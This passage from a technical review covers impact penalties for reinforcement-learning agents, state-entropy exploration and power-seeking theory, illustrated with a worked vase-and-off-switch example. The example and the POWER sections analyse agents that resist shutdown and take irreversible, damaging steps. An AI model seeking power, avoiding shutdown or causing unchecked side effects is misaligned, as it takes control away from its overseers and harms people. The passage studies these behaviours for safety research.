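| Doing nothing from the start | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Only losses count | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The tests don't isolate the difference between the two measures, because the relative reachability agent also had a different baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests with their choices on both. It is more surprising that random auxiliary goals worked. The agents had 30, each with a random reward for every state, and 5 were enough in the box test. Turner and colleagues infer that the values of different goals are correlated, so an agent that stays able to pursue a few random goals will usually stay able to pursue the one people care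 about.

The agents also had a lot of help. Turner and colleagues' agents planned with a perfect model of the grid, except for the simpler one-step version and the agent with no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues chose λ using the hidden performance score, which the designer of a real system would not have. The auxiliary values in Turner and colleagues' tests came from 6,000 training episodes, the first 4,000 of which consisted of random actions. In those episodes, the penalty did not influence what the agent did to the box or the person.

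### A larger test in SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) judged that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments. Their SafeLife environment is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each grid cell lives or dies according to how many living neighbours it has. An agent walks through the grid and can create or destroy living cells next to it. Small disturbances can grow into large ones, and a level has billions of possible states.

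Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. In three, the agent earns reward for building grey cells in marked places, and in the fourth, for removing red cells. The levels also contain patterns of green cells that have no effect on the reward. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of each episode with where they would have been without the agent. It is the least total movement of cells needed to turn one arrangement into the other, and disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4.

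Learning values for many random goals would have taken far too much experience, so the agent had a single auxiliary goal. Training had three phases:

1. For 100,000 steps the agent acts at random. The images from this phase train an encoder that compresses each image into one number.
2. That number becomes the auxiliary reward. For 1 million steps the agent learns how much of it it could collect after each action.
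3. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent learns the task with the penalty, while λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

The comparison agent trained with the same algorithm, PPO, for all 5 million steps, but without a penalty. The task with more green patterns had an extra million steps. The results average 18 runs per task over four sets of eight levels.

| Task | Reward relative to PPO | Side effects relative to PPO |
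|---|---|---|
| Build, easy | higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | about equal | about 75% |
| Build, more green patterns | lower | 63% |
| Build, with random new cells | 111% | 39% |

A cruder penalty, proportional to the number of cells that differ from the starting state, led to fewer side effects than attainable utility in two of the tasks. But agents trained with it always earned less reward, and usually earned none in the task with random new cells. Part of the difference is that attainable utility only lightly penalizes changes the agent can soon reverse. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states are always within k steps of each other, the value of any goal with rewards from 0 to 1 differs between them by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With the γ of 0.97 used in SafeLife, moving a crate that the agent can put back in 3 steps changes the value by at most 2.9, compared with up to 33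 for an irreversible change.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a second set of runs on the easy building task, side effects with the same settings were just over half of PPO's, instead of 28 per cent, and Turner and colleagues note that the results seem sensitive to which levels the computer generates. They also tested most agents on the same levels used for training. When every episode took place in a new level, side effects tended to increase, but the penalty still gave lower side-effect scores than PPO. Nobody knows why four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one, which is the reverse of what happened in the small grids.

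The agent spends 1.1 million of its 5 million steps with no penalty, and the penalty is small when it first applies. A robot trained this way could break the vase long before it would be penalized for doing so. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their method affects the finished policy and that the agent can still make serious mistakes during training. These early phases resemble reward-free pretraining, since the agent explores without a task and trains an encoder on what it finds. As with APT, the effect of breaking the vase on the agent's reward then depends on the encoder. If breaking the vase doesn't change how much of the encoder's output the agent could collect, the agent receives no penalty for it.

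### Objections and replies

Doing nothing is not always a sensible baseline. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent driving on a motorway, where inaction probably ends in a crash. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash, an agent with the stepwise baseline gets no extra penalty for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest a baseline in which the car follows the road, but it is hard to define such a policy without reference to the task. In 2020 they added that the baseline only has to describe what happens by default, so that the agent isn't penalized for outcomes it did not cause. That is a fair account of the baseline's purpose, but it doesn't solve the problem of the unpenalized coffee spill.

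Rollouts that assume the agent does nothing after its next action have a related flaw. A robot that jumps cannot prepare to land, so it falls over in the simulation. Lindner and colleagues propose using the agent's own policy in the rollout instead.

There is no agreed solution to offsetting either. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed letting the agent undo its actions and using the task reward to protect the result, for example by rewarding the robot whenever the vase is intact. Lindner and colleagues see three problems with this. A reward large enough to protect the result may also outweigh the penalty for side effects of maintaining it. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps earning reward after completing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off. They would prefer to use a causal model to identify the consequences of reaching the goal and let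 the agent undo everything else, but they have no version for tasks without a goal state.

In chaotic environments, almost every action appears to have large side effects. A robot that crosses a room may change the weather weeks later, so its future differs in countless details from the one in which it stood still. A high λ therefore keeps the robot from ever moving, while a low one may let it do real harm. Describing states more coarsely helps only partly, because the weather still differs in a coarse description. Lindner and colleagues favour Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein's suggestion to compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, instead of two particular courses of events, but in 2021 they knew of no method that did so.

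Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, object that these methods assume the agent can see the whole state, which is rarely true outside games, and that errors accumulate in long rollouts. They concede that attainable utility preservation may be less vulnerable because it only requires the agent to learn values, which it can do without seeing the whole state. Turner and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2019 that an agent could first learn to handle vases and to clean, then use the values of those skills as its auxiliary goals. But in 2020 they wrote that tests under partial observation had yet to be done.

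Schimpf and Fluri also object to the unpenalised learning period. If the agent learns its values in a simulation, they may be wrong for the real world, and if it learns them in the real world, nothing prevents it from doing damage while it learns. Turner and colleagues answer that their penalty should be compatible with separate methods for safe exploration. This is plausible, but they did not test such a combination.

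A penalty on the size of an effect also ignores whether the effect is good or bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for every kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a large amount of harmless waste. The penalty would also discourage it from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even at no cost. Designers can choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people value, but they then have to specify those values, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

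Schimpf and Fluri take this further and argue that an AI system may have to do something drastic to protect people, for example from another AI system. Readers of their essay replied that a system could start with strict limits and relax them later, or ask a human before any action with a large effect. Schimpf and Fluri liked both ideas but doubted that people would understand a very capable system's plans well enough to approve them. No one in this exchange presented experiments. Asking first is reasonable for a household robot, because it should seldom need to cause large effects and a person can usually judge them.

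Finally, the designer has to choose λ. Turner and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be narrow, so a single reduction could take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. In SafeLife, the agent worked well with a final λ of 0.1, became more cautious at 0.5, and stopped moving at higher values. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the attainable utility penalty to language-model agents and adjust λ during use, raising it after a harmful outcome and lowering it after a harmless one.

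## Where the two objectives conflict, worked out on a small example

A designer could give one robot both objectives by rewarding it for state entropy and subtracting an impact penalty. In a room with only four states, we can calculate exactly what the robot would do. This example is our own illustration, not a published result.

### A room with four states

A robot can stand at position A or position B, and a vase stands at B. At each step the robot can stay put or move to the other position, and at B it can also smash the vase. States A and B are the two positions with the vase whole, and A′ and B′ are the same positions with it broken. Smashing the vase takes the robot from B to B′. It can then move between A′ and B′, but it can't return to A or B during the episode. Each episode starts at A and has four time steps, after which the experimenters reset the room with a whole vase.

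| Behaviour | States visited | State entropy | Penalty at each time step | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idling | A, A, A, A | 0 bits | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Pacing | A, B, A, B | 1 bit | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Smashing | A, B, B′, A′ | 2 bits | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |

The penalty is undiscounted relative reachability, the fraction of all states that the robot can't reach now but could still reach if it had done nothing. A robot that does nothing stays at A and can reach all four states. A robot at B can also reach all four, so moving there incurs no penalty. Once the vase is broken, two of the four states are out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5 at every time step until the reset.

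The entropy maximiser prefers pacing to idling, and without discounting the penalty is 0 for both. The objectives conflict only over smashing, which has the highest entropy and is the only behaviour with a penalty. Discounting adds a small conflict over movement, because an agent at B is one step away from A. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is 0.025 for standing at B and 0.475 for having a broken vase, or 19 times as much, so smashing remains the main conflict.

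### Entropy minus a penalty

The combined objective is

maximise H(d) − λ × average penalty,

where λ is the price, in bits, of one unit of deviation. Suppose the robot smashes the vase in some of its episodes and paces in the rest. Let q be the share of its time, over all episodes, in which the vase is broken. Whether the vase is whole or broken, the robot divides its time evenly between the two positions, which contributes 1 bit. The condition of the vase contributes h(q), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The average penalty is q/2, so the objective becomes

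1 + h(q) − λq/2.

The derivative of h(q) is log₂((1 − q)/q). Setting it equal to λ/2 gives

q = 1/(1 + 2^(λ/2)).

In an episode where the agent smashes the vase, the vase is broken for half the episode, so the probability of a smash in each episode is 2q. No other behaviour does better, because two positions can contribute at most 1 bit of entropy.

| λ | Share of time with a broken vase | Probability of smashing per episode | State entropy in bits |
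|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 1.01 |

At high values of λ, each increase of 2 roughly halves the probability that the robot breaks a vase, but no finite λ brings it to 0. APT's pretraining on simulated robots lasted five million steps, which would be 1.25 million of these episodes. Over that many episodes, the robot would break about 76,000 vases with λ = 10 and about 2,400 with λ = 20.

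These figures are for the exact optimum, which is only slightly better than pure pacing. The best mixture scores log₂(1 + 2^(−λ/2)) bits higher, which is 0.044 with λ = 10 and 0.0014 with λ = 20. A slightly inaccurate learning algorithm could easily miss a gain that small and settle on leaving the vase alone, or it could smash the vase more often than is optimal.

The amount of smashing also depends on the baseline. With the stepwise baseline that Krakovna and colleagues favour, the robot is penalised 0.5 when it smashes the vase and nothing afterwards, so the average penalty for a smashing episode falls from 0.25 to 0.125. The best share becomes 1/(1 + 2^(λ/4)), and with λ = 10 the robot smashes the vase in 30 per cent of episodes instead of 6 per cent. The designer would have to double λ to get the same protection.

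### Why the probability never reaches zero

The marginal reward for a state, −log₂ d(s), has no upper limit. If the vase is broken for a share q of the time, d(s) is q/2 for each state with a broken vase and (1 − q)/2 for each state with a whole one, so a unit of time with a broken vase earns log₂((1 − q)/q) bits more than a unit with a whole one. The penalty for that unit is λ/2 however rare the breakage is. For any finite λ, the extra reward therefore exceeds the penalty when q is small enough. A strict limit on damage, unlike a penalty, could keep q at 0.

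*Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) describes an agent's goals as a distribution over the outcomes it wants. An agent can seek the most desirable outcomes on average, or it can try to match the whole distribution. The paper shows that matching the distribution is the same as seeking desirable outcomes while also maximising the entropy of the outcomes that occur.

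In the four-state room, the target distribution gives a weight of 1 to each state where the vase is whole and 2^(−λ/2) to each state where it is broken. The broken states' share of the total weight is the q calculated above. The penalty therefore reduces how often the robot aims to be in a broken state, but not to zero. With the penalty alone, the robot would leave the vase intact at any λ above 0.

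Millidge and colleagues relate this to probability matching in people. When one option pays off 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, people often choose the worse one about a tenth of the time. They suggest that the extra exploration might make up for the loss when conditions change. That argument doesn't apply well to the vase example, because with λ = 10 the robot breaks a vase in about one of every 16 episodes, and after the first few breakages it has little left to learn from breaking another.

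Two changes to the objective do bring the probability to 0:

- **Measure entropy within each episode.** Smashing then scores 2 − λ/4 and pacing scores 1, so the robot always smashes the vase if λ is below 4 and never does if λ is above 4. A single episode can't contain a tiny share of a broken vase, which limits the marginal reward. Longer episodes allow smaller shares, and with 1,000 steps the threshold rises to about 21.
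- **Cap the reward for unvisited states.** With Hazan and colleagues' smoothing constant σ set to 0.00005, the robot leaves the vase alone once λ reaches about 30.

Approximating the entropy reward can also make the conflict worse. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) rewards the agent with −log p(s), where p is a Gaussian distribution fitted to the states it has visited. Suppose one coordinate is 0 for a whole vase and 1 for a broken one, and the vase is broken 1 per cent of the time. The exact entropy reward for a broken vase is 4.6 nats higher than for a whole one. Under the fitted Gaussian it is 49.5 nats higher, because the Gaussian is very narrow along a coordinate that rarely varies. A penalty large enough to offset the exact reward would then be much too small.

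### How APT's reward differs

In its simplest form, APT's reward is ln(1 + distance), so it has a maximum if the distance does. Liu and Abbeel end their encoder with a tanh function, which keeps each of its 15 outputs between −1 and 1. Two encoded states can therefore be at most 2√15, or about 7.7, apart, and the reward can be at most ln(1 + 2√15), or about 2.17. The version that raises each distance to the 15th power has a maximum of about 31.

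In the four-state room, a time step with a broken vase could then earn at most 2.17 more reward than one with a whole vase, before a penalty of λ/2. Any λ above 4.3 would remove the incentive to smash the vase, but the exact entropy objective has no such threshold.

However, Liu and Abbeel divide the reward by its running average, which weakens this protection. If the average has fallen to 0.05, a state's reward after the division can be as high as 43, and λ must exceed 87. A robot that only paces fills its replay buffer with copies of A and B, so their rewards and the running average approach 0. The maximum divided reward for a state with a broken vase then grows without limit, like the marginal reward in the exact objective. Dividing the penalty by the same average would avoid this, because the reward and the penalty would keep their relative size.

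APT's reward for a state fades as copies of that state fill the buffer and returns when the old copies drop out. An APT agent with a low λ would therefore probably smash vases in bursts, whereas the exact maximiser smashes them at a steady rate. This prediction follows from the formulas, and the published APT experiments don't test it. *ELEMENT* (2024) describes the fading reward as a problem that Proto-RL and RE3 also have.

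### Minimising entropy changes things too

In the four-state room, an agent that minimises entropy idles at A, with 0 bits of entropy and no penalty. Idling gives zero entropy only because nothing in the room moves unless the robot moves it, so the example does not show that penalising impact is the opposite of maximising entropy in general.

In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built an agent that minimises state entropy, which they described as the opposite of state-entropy exploration. After each step, the agent fits a probability model p to the states seen so far in the episode. The reward for the next state s is log p(s), so familiar states earn more. The policy also receives the model's parameters and the current time step, because the same state can earn little early in an episode and a lot once it is familiar.

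The SMiRL agent does best in what Berseth and colleagues call unstable environments, where surprising things happen even if the agent does nothing. In *Tetris*, blocks keep falling and pile up in random arrangements. The most predictable board is nearly empty, so the agent learned to clear rows. Averaged over six runs, it played almost perfectly without access to the score. Agents with novelty rewards built more and more distinct patterns of blocks, and their scores got worse.

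In another test, Berseth and colleagues placed a simulated humanoid robot near a cliff edge, on a pedestal or on a treadmill. The SMiRL agent learned to steady itself. The novelty-seeking agents jumped off the cliff and the pedestal and rolled around on the treadmill, so they fell more often and in more varied ways. This is one of the few experiments that count harmful events while an agent seeks novelty, but the events are the robot's own falls, which don't affect its surroundings. The novelty rewards also came from prediction errors, so the results are only indirect evidence about state entropy.

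An agent that makes its world predictable may have to change it a great deal. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that builds a shelter against the weather. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) imagine an agent that fences in a wandering goat so that it always knows where the goat is. They also tested a simple version with two rooms, one empty and one containing two moving particles. The agent sees only a small area around itself and can stop a particle by tagging it.

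Their results depended on which entropy the agent minimised. An agent that minimised the surprise of its own observations often hid in the empty room. One that only reduced its uncertainty about the world found the particles and watched them. The agent that minimised the entropy of its estimated state-visitation distribution found the particles and stopped them. This is a side effect under the definition used in the side-effect literature, because nobody had asked the agent to stop the particles and they would have kept moving if it had done nothing.

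### An entropy maximiser that intervenes less

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) trained both kinds of agent in the same environments, rewarding the minimiser with log p(s) and the maximiser with −log p(s). In a static maze, the maximiser explored and found the exit, while the minimiser stood still. In an environment with randomly moving butterflies, the minimiser caught them, which stopped them from moving, and the maximiser learned to avoid catching them.

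The table adds the four-state room and an assessment of each result under relative reachability. Hugessen and colleagues did not measure impact, so the last column is derived from the definition of relative reachability, with doing nothing as the baseline and assuming that a caught butterfly doesn't come back during the episode.

| Environment | Entropy maximiser | Entropy minimiser | Who incurs a penalty |
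|---|---|---|---|
| Static maze | explores | stands still | neither |
| Butterflies | leaves them flying | catches them | the minimiser |
| Four-state room | smashes the vase | idles | the maximiser |

In the butterfly environment, the entropy maximiser has less impact than the minimiser, because catching a butterfly reduces variety. But an exact maximiser with full control would still catch some butterflies. If one butterfly can be in any of the larger map's 1,024 cells, being caught is one more state, and a maximiser that visited all the states equally would spend about a thousandth of its time in it. Hugessen and colleagues' maximiser modelled each cell separately, so having caught a butterfly didn't count as a state.

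Minimising entropy doesn't always protect a vase either, because a broken vase is as still as a whole one. If a draught keeps rocking the vase, smashing it may even make the room more predictable. Berseth and colleagues suggest that surprise minimisation could discourage unusual behaviour that the designer of a reward didn't intend. They also show that a designer can put chosen states in the model at the start, such as a desired *Tetris* board, which the agent then tries to reproduce. Starting with images of a tidy room would give the agent a reason to keep the vase whole, but also a reason to stop people from moving things, which is the same interference incentive that a starting-state baseline creates.

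Several researchers combine the two directions. Berseth and colleagues found that a novelty bonus helped their agent learn a better walk on the treadmill. The bonus compares states with all earlier experience, while SMiRL compares them only with the current episode, so an agent can look for new ways to keep each episode predictable. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) alternates between two policies, one that tries to create surprising situations and one that tries to make things predictable again. The second policy could pick up a chair that the first had knocked over, but it could not mend a vase that the first had broken.

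Hugessen and colleagues' main proposal is an agent that chooses between maximising and minimising at the start of each episode. It learns which to choose from the score

|H − H_random| / H_random,

where H is the entropy of the agent's episode and H_random is the average entropy of an agent that acts at random. This has the same structure as an impact penalty, with a baseline and a measure of deviation, but the agent is rewarded for deviating. It chose to maximise entropy in the maze and to minimise it in *Tetris*. On the large butterfly map it minimised entropy and caught more than half of the butterflies. This score comes closer to being the reverse of an impact penalty than state entropy does, because it directly favours whichever objective makes the bigger difference to the world. In July 2026, *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*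 (2026) used the small maze and butterfly environments to look for one objective that works in both, with no choice of direction.

### RIDE: a reward for change

Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, reward change itself. The name stands for "rewarding impact-driven exploration", and the reward for a step is

‖φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)‖ / √N(sₜ₊₁).

Here φ is an encoder, so the numerator is the distance between the encoded states before and after the action. N is the number of times the agent has visited the new state in the current episode. Without N, the agent could collect reward forever by switching a light on and off.

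Suppose the encoder places A and B a distance of 1 apart, and a whole and a broken vase a distance of w apart. Pacing earns 1 for the first move and 1/√2 for each of the two returns to a familiar position, or 2.41 in total. Smashing the vase on the second move earns 1 + w + 1, so the robot smashes it if w is above 0.41. With w = 1, subtracting the relative reachability penalty at each time step prevents this once λ exceeds 0.59. There is therefore a threshold, as there is for APT, though its value is not comparable with the earlier ones because the units differ. In this small case, a finite penalty restrains an agent rewarded for impact, but not one that maximises entropy over many episodes.

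RIDE's reward, however, does not shrink over training. Without a side-effect penalty, a robot would earn as much for breaking its thousandth vase as for breaking its first, provided that each episode starts with an unbroken vase.

Raileanu and Rocktäschel tested RIDE in grid mazes of rooms and doors whose layout changes every episode. They recorded the average reward for each kind of action over 100 episodes. With the novelty bonus RND, the average reward differed little between kinds of action.

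| Action | RIDE | RND |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | 0.0490 | 0.0032 |
| Moving forward | 0.0181 | 0.0026 |
| Turning | 0.0071 | 0.0031 |

The emphasis on doors was useful. After training on changing ten-room mazes without any task reward, the RIDE agent explored all ten rooms within an episode, while a count-based agent reached the fourth room and the RND agent the third. RIDE was also the only method tested that solved the hardest tasks.

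Even a direct reward for impact does not always conflict with a side-effect penalty. RIDE rewards the agent for the size of the change it makes, while relative reachability penalises it for losing the ability to reach states. Opening a door earns a high RIDE reward, and undiscounted relative reachability does not penalise it if the agent can close the door again. Breaking a vase may also earn a high reward, but it may incur a high penalty too. Raileanu and Rocktäschel say that future algorithms should distinguish desirable from undesirable impact so that agents act safely, but RIDE does not make this distinction.

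### Are the aims opposites?

The opposite of maximising state entropy is minimising it, which led agents to stop particles and catch butterflies. Penalising side effects is a different aim, and it conflicts with maximising entropy only when an irreversible step leads to states the agent would otherwise miss and the entropy measure registers the difference. In the four-state room, the robot can reach 1 bit of entropy, half the maximum of 2, without any penalty, but it must break the vase to gain any more.

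The share of the available entropy that requires irreversible steps varies. In a large building with 1,024 robot positions and one vase, being able to break the vase doubles the number of states, since each position then has a whole-vase and a broken-vase version. This adds only 1 bit, so the robot can get 10 of the 11 bits without touching the vase. With ten vases that it can break separately, the maximum is 20 bits, and half of that depends on breaking vases. An encoder that ignores vases would remove the incentive to break them in both cases.

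The evidence for this conflict consists of arguments and small examples like this one. A brief search found no study that scores a state-entropy agent with an impact measure. The closest was *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), which compares people and artificial agents on entropy, information gain and empowerment. Children reached entropy at least as high as the agents'. Empowerment is the closest of the three to impact, but it measures potential influence, not what an agent has already changed. An experimenter could test the conflict directly with existing tools by pretraining an APT agent in SafeLife and counting the green cells it disturbs, with and without a penalty.

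## Keeping options open and seeking power

If an agent that maximises state entropy smashes the vase in the four-state room, it cannot return to A or B until the reset. The agent benefits from visiting many states, but whether it protects its access to them depends on how much time it has left and which states it has already visited.

### An off switch in the room

To extend our own illustration, suppose the room has a fifth state, "off", which the robot can enter from any of the other four and can never leave. Suppose also that the objective is the long-run entropy of a single endless run. A robot that paces between two positions forever gets 1 bit, while one that is off gets 0. The robot therefore avoids the off state and has a reason to stop anybody from switching it off.

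It has no such reason to protect the vase. Smashing it replaces two states with two others, and pacing among the shards also gives 1 bit. If the robot could push the shards back and forth between two arrangements, breaking the vase would let it visit four states and get 2 bits, so it would smash the vase. It would leave the vase alone if the shards blocked position B.

If each episode lasts five time steps and then resets, the best plan is to visit A, B, B′, A′ and then the off state, which has to come last because the robot can't leave it. The robot then spends a fifth of its time in each state, for an entropy of log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. A robot that never switches off can visit only four states and gets at most 2 bits, while one that switches off straight after A gets only 0.72 bits.

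Longer episodes keep the same proportions. With 1,000 steps, the robot should spend 400 with the vase whole, 400 with it broken and the last 200 switched off. Switching it off at step 500 would lower the entropy of its state visits from 2.32 to 1.86 bits, so it has a reason to resist. It switches itself off after step 800, but in an endless run it would never do so. Resistance to shutdown therefore depends on the horizon and on the number of other states. With 1,023 other states, the robot should spend only one step in 1,024 switched off.

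The long-run result also depends on measuring each run separately. If the entropy is calculated over many runs combined, the robot can choose a plan at random at the start of each run. It keeps the vase whole in two fifths of the runs, breaks it in two fifths and switches itself off in the remaining fifth. The combined visits are spread evenly over all five states, which gives 2.32 bits again.

### POWER

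Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked a related question about agents with ordinary rewards. They wanted to know whether most goals give an agent a reason to keep its options open. They understand power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it by averaging over reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

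Here R is a reward function drawn at random from a chosen distribution, V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward an agent could expect from state s under R, and E is the average over draws of R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent in the off state collects the same reward forever, so its POWER is the average reward, ½. A very patient agent elsewhere in the room can go to the best state it can reach and stay there. The best of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1). While the vase is whole, the agent can reach all five states, so its POWER approaches 5/6, or about 0.83, as γ approaches 1. Once the vase is broken, it can reach only three, and its POWER approaches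 0.75.

These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If the agent's only possible goal is to be off, the off state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore look for comparisons that hold for most ways of assigning the same rewards to different states.

### What the theorems say

Each policy, when run from a given state, produces a visitation distribution. The central condition is that one state's set of distributions contains a relabelled copy of another's, where the relabelling swaps some pairs of states and leaves the rest unchanged. The first state then has at least as many options as the second. In the room, we can swap A with A′ and B with B′. Everything the robot can do after breaking the vase then has a counterpart with the vase whole, and the robot with a whole vase can also break it.

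When this condition holds, at least as many reassignments of the rewards give more POWER to the state with more options as give more to the state with fewer. The result is true for every discount factor and every starting distribution of bounded rewards. The proof uses the swap to pair each reassignment that favours the state with fewer options with one that favours the state with more.

A similar result holds for actions. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many reassignments as the second. This requires that the agent can reach the states that follow each action only by taking that action. Turner and colleagues describe these symmetries as hard to satisfy. For agents that maximise long-run average reward, they prove a more widely applicable version, which compares only where an agent can end up. Such agents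 tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay forever, provided there are other such states.

If the five states in the room have five different rewards, a robot that maximises its average reward goes to the best state and stays there. Off is the best state in one fifth of the reassignments, so the robot avoids shutdown in the other four fifths. *Pac-Man* is a larger example. Being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while a living player has thousands of ways to carry on, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even if they have nothing to do with the game's score.

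The protection for the vase is weaker. Turner and colleagues write that optimal policies tend not to break a vase immediately, since doing so reduces the available options. Breaking the vase in our room reduces POWER, but the robot still has to do it under two fifths of the reassignments, which make A′ or B′ the best state. Another two fifths favour A or B, and in the last fifth the robot leaves the vase alone only because it switches itself off. The paper also includes an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

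### How far the result reaches

The theorems apply to optimal policies in fully observable environments with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to other settings, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a chapter extending the theory to learned policies. They also conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from other agents.

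Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent maximises its own values, not rearrangements of them. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its values would make it resist. The number of rearrangements that lead to resistance matters only if training is about as likely to produce one arrangement as another. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements are more likely than others and that designers try to specify good rewards, but add that rewards that avoid the problem may be hard to find. The theorems are therefore better evidence about an agent with arbitrary goals than about one with carefully chosen goals.

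Thorstad also proposes replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state could be a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. If agents really would go there, designers have an easy remedy for resistance to shutdown. The alternative is that a sophisticated agent would regard all of Dreamland as equivalent to being off, in which case counting states was already a poor guide to its behaviour.

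An agent that maximises state entropy cannot make that second response, because counting states is its objective. If the off switch in our room led to eight idle states instead of one, the robot would press the switch itself, because it could get 3 bits of entropy there in the long run, compared with 1 bit from pacing. With APT or Proto-RL, this would happen only if the encoder placed the eight states far enough apart.

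### Why state entropy falls outside the theorems

If an agent can stay in either of two states and each state has a fixed reward, alternating between them is never strictly better than staying in the better one. Turner and colleagues can therefore ignore policies that alternate. State entropy is not a fixed reward, and an agent that maximises it would alternate in the same position.

Counting reassignments doesn't help either. Entropy depends only on the shares of time spent in each state, not on which state has which share, so relabelling the states always gives the same objective and leaves no other versions to count.

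The same symmetry leads to a simple result that resembles the theorems. Suppose the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another. Then for every visitation distribution the agent could get from the second action, it could get one with the same shares, and so the same entropy, from the first. The highest entropy the agent can reach after the first action is therefore at least as high as after the second, without the theorems' qualifier "most". This result follows from the formula for entropy, and Turner and colleagues do not claim it.

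However, the argument no longer holds once the agent has visited some of the states, because they are no longer interchangeable with the new ones. After two steps at A and B in a four-step episode, the robot gains nothing new by going back, so it smashes the vase. An agent with a fixed reward can benefit from an option without using it, but the entropy maximiser benefits only by using it, so it tends to take irreversible steps late, after it has spent enough time in the states it will no longer be able to reach.

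### A reward for future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues turned the value of open options into a safety measure in their 2020 paper. Their agent has a current task and receives an additional reward for its ability to do a second, unknown task afterwards:

r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σ F(i) Vᵢ*(s), with the sum running over all possible future tasks i.

Each future task is to reach a particular goal state. F(i) is the probability of task i, and in the paper all goal states are equally likely. Vᵢ*(s) is the reachability of the goal from s, which in a deterministic world is γᴺ for a goal N steps away. D(s) is 1 when the current task has ended. Before that, it is 1 − γ, the chance that the task ends at any given step. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter compared with the current one.

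Like POWER, this reward averages optimal values over many possible goals. In the five-state room with γ = 0.9, the average value of a future task is 0.87 at A, 0.56 at A′ with the vase broken, and 0.20 when the robot is off. The reward therefore discourages breaking the vase. A reward for being able to return to the start is the special case in which returning there is the only future task.

But the agent also benefits from preserving options that would have disappeared without it. In the sushi restaurant, once the customer has eaten the dish, no future task involving it is possible, so the agent can increase its additional reward by taking the food away.

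Krakovna and colleagues use a world with two states to show how easily this happens. We can think of them as "dish on the belt" and "dish eaten". By default the first leads to the second, from which there is no way back, but the agent can also act to keep the dish where it is. It earns more by doing so whenever

F(dish on the belt) > (1 − γ) F(dish eaten).

With γ = 0.99, the agent has a reason to intervene unless a task that needs the dish to have been eaten is at least 100 times as likely as one that needs the dish.

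An additional reward creates an interference incentive if, without the reward for the current task, some policy would earn more than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. A reward for state entropy almost always creates one, since an agent that does nothing in a still room has an entropy of 0. Harmless pacing counts as interference under this definition, as does smashing things, because neither serves a task.

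### Taking away credit for what would have been lost

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary reference agent. The reference agent follows the baseline policy from the start, for as many steps as the real agent has taken. Both then attempt the future task, and the real agent gets credit only when both have reached the goal. If one needs n steps and the other n′, the value of the task in a deterministic world is

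γ^max(n, n′) = min(γⁿ, γⁿ′).

If the customer would have eaten the dish by now, the reference agent can never reach a state that contains it. A task involving the dish is then worth 0 whatever the real agent does, so the real agent gains nothing by taking the dish. If the real agent breaks a vase that the reference agent still has, it loses the value of every task that needs the vase. In deterministic worlds, this method gives the agent the same incentives as the relative reachability penalty.

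It removes the interference incentive because the larger of n and n′ is never less than n′, so no task can be worth more to the real agent than γⁿ′. An agent that follows the baseline gets exactly this amount for every task, so no other policy can earn more additional reward.

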